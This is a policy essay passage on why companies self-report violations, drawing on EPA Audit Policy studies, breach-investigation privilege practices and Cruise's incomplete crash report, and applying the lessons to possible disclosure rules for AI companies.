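
In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to reward companies that found and reported their own violations. Its Audit Policy reduces the "gravity" part of a fine, which is the part meant to punish. The EPA still collects the "economic benefit" part, which takes back what the company gained, for example by not buying pollution control equipment. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent another. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets 75 percent off the gravity part. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

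By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's Audit Policy, and the agency described use of the policy as widespread. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what companies had disclosed by comparing 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that the EPA had brought in the ordinary way.

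Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations, compared with 17 percent in the EPA's ordinary cases. The average fine for a disclosed violation was $5,674 before any discount, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases.

The telephone company GTE accounts for some of the pattern. A 1998 EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations, of which 511 were GTE's failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Such notices can matter because emergency crews need to know what might spill. But failing to file one is a different kind of problem from releasing acid into a river, which companies rarely reported.

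One possible reason is the structure of the fine. If *F* is the full fine and *x* is the gravity share, a company that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*). A company that stays silent pays *pF* on average, where *p* is its chance of being caught, so reporting is cheaper when *x* is greater than 1 − *p*. GTE's economic benefit was $52,264, while the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total. Reporting therefore made financial sense if GTE thought its chance of being caught was above roughly 2 percent. A factory that had saved a large amount by not treating its waste would still owe that amount if it reported. If gravity made up only a third of its fine, it would report only if it thought its chance of being caught was more than two in three.

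The risk of private lawsuits may also have discouraged companies from disclosing more serious violations. Many environmental statutes let citizens sue polluters. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that citizens generally have no case over a reporting failure that a company has corrected and disclosed, but may have one over an illegal discharge. They also consider whether some companies disclosed minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones, and whether missing forms are cheaper to find than leaks. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

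The policy's terms, which excluded violations that had caused serious harm, must explain part of the result, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much companies chose to hide. Even so, an AI disclosure scheme with the same terms might collect hundreds of reports of late filings and missing disclaimers while the conversations that hurt someone stayed in the company's logs.

### Who came forward, and what happened next

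In *Turning Themselves In*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined what leads a facility to use the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had targeted them for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Inspections and targeting both give a company reason to raise its estimate of *p*. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2007) summarised the early studies as showing that companies are most likely to report their own violations when they fear getting caught.

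*Turning Themselves In* also tested the effects of two kinds of state law: those that grant immunity to companies that report and correct their violations, and those that make audit documents privileged. It found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure and none that privilege did.

That result is only weak evidence against the idea that fear of lawsuits explains most corporate silence. Federal courts don't have to honour a state's privilege, and the privilege protects the audit documents, not the violation that the company reveals to the EPA.

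*Corporate self policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies whose violations were discovered in other ways. It concluded that agencies could do relatively little to encourage self-policing.

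The comparison group may partly explain the difference. It consisted of companies whose violations regulators had found, and because regulators find violations through inspections, these companies had probably been inspected often. If inspections also prompted other companies to disclose violations, both groups would have high inspection rates, making the effect hard to detect. Like the others, the study still found that large companies used the policy more and that most disclosed violations were of reporting requirements.

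*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether facilities that disclosed their own violations behaved better than similar facilities that did not. It matched facilities exactly by industry and by the number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This left 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed violations.

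After disclosing violations, facilities had 20 percent fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, than expected from the comparison group. This was a drop of about 0.35 releases a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17 percent less often. Both effects came from facilities with clean recent records, where releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent. Among facilities with recent violations, neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

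Toffel and Short (2011), in the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, concluded that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing had earned the lighter scrutiny. Matching makes that more credible, but it can't rule out that something else, such as hiring a better safety manager, led a factory both to disclose violations and to improve. The release figures also come from the facilities' own reports to the EPA, so they would fall if some facilities reported spills less carefully once inspectors visited less often.

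Inspectors disagreed about companies that disclose their own violations. One told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of such a company, while another said he would be more suspicious because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A company lawyer cannot know in advance which inspector will handle a disclosure, and an AI company that might deal with any of fifty attorneys general faces a wider range of possible reactions.

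### What breach lawyers keep off paper

Fear of lawsuits can also affect what a company writes down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, is based on interviews with more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

After a cyberattack, a company usually needs outside investigators to work out how the intruders got in. A law firm often hires them so that the company can claim legal privilege. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that, to preserve this privilege, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the company's defences. The lawyers also restricted direct contact between the investigators and the company, and limited which employees could read the findings. They frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything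 in writing, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

The lawyers had grounds for caution. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it the forensic report on a breach that had affected about 100 million people. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have obtained a similar one for business reasons. Capital One had also shared it with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. The ruling gave lawyers at other companies an obvious reason to share such reports with fewer people.

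If nobody writes a full account of why a system failed, the engineers who have to repair it can't read one and an enforcer can't subpoena one, though investigators could work out some of what happened from the server logs.

Interviews can show that these practices exist and why people follow them, but not how many companies follow them or how many later attacks franker reports would have prevented. The lawyers worried mainly about customers' lawsuits, so the study is more informative about private liability than about fear of enforcers.

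Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods suggest keeping an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A chatbot company might then have to reveal the model version, the conversation and the active safeguards, but could keep private an engineer's blunt opinion about why the safeguards failed. Families would get the facts without some of the most damaging quotations. It would be hard to decide what to disclose when the engineer's opinion was the only evidence that the company had expected the failure.

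### The case for penalties

Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that if *F* is zero and nobody can sue, a company loses nothing by staying silent and will report only if reporting is free or brings some benefit. This is a problem for anyone who would give up penalties to gain candour. Even aviation's waiver of penalties is valuable only because the FAA can suspend a pilot's certificate.

Toffel and Short cite environmental studies with similar findings, in which recently inspected companies were more likely to obey rules requiring them to report their own pollution and violations. They also cite a 2008 review of voluntary environmental programmes, many without serious monitoring, which found that participants did no better than other companies. An AI reporting scheme that depended on goodwill could easily be as ineffective, collecting little information even if its forms were well designed.

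A duty to report doesn't guarantee an honest report either. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021 and can penalise companies for withholding them. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company left it out of its first report, which was due within a day, and out of the update it filed ten days after the crash.

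The omission mattered because the driving software caused the dragging, which happened after the car's first stop. Cruise's report would have shown readers only a robotaxi that braked hard in a situation a human had created, so an engineer at a rival company would have had no reason to check whether their company's vehicles might also pull over with someone underneath.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the department the full video the day after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report to it regularly for at least two years. Cruise also paid California's utilities commission $112,500. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation,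 and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Limited-use protection might not have made Cruise more candid. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, found that the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. A promise that NHTSA would not use the report against Cruise would not have addressed that concern. Quinn Emanuel also concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise made its admission to prosecutors, who were independent of the company and could compel evidence.

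The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise had other problems by then, so the false reports weren't the only cause of its collapse. But a company deciding whether to leave a fact out of a report will probably give more weight to the suspension than to the fines.

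Punishing misleading reports works only if someone can discover what was left out. The San Francisco crash had an injured pedestrian, emergency crews and video. If an AI company left out part of what an agent did in an internal test, there might be no witnesses outside the company. Suppose the penalty for a misleading report is $10 million and the chance of discovering the omission is 2 percent. The expected penalty is then $200,000, while disclosing the omitted information might have led to a lawsuit. Tripling the penalty would raise the expected penalty to only $600,000. An enforcer might gain more by protecting the engineers who know what was omitted.
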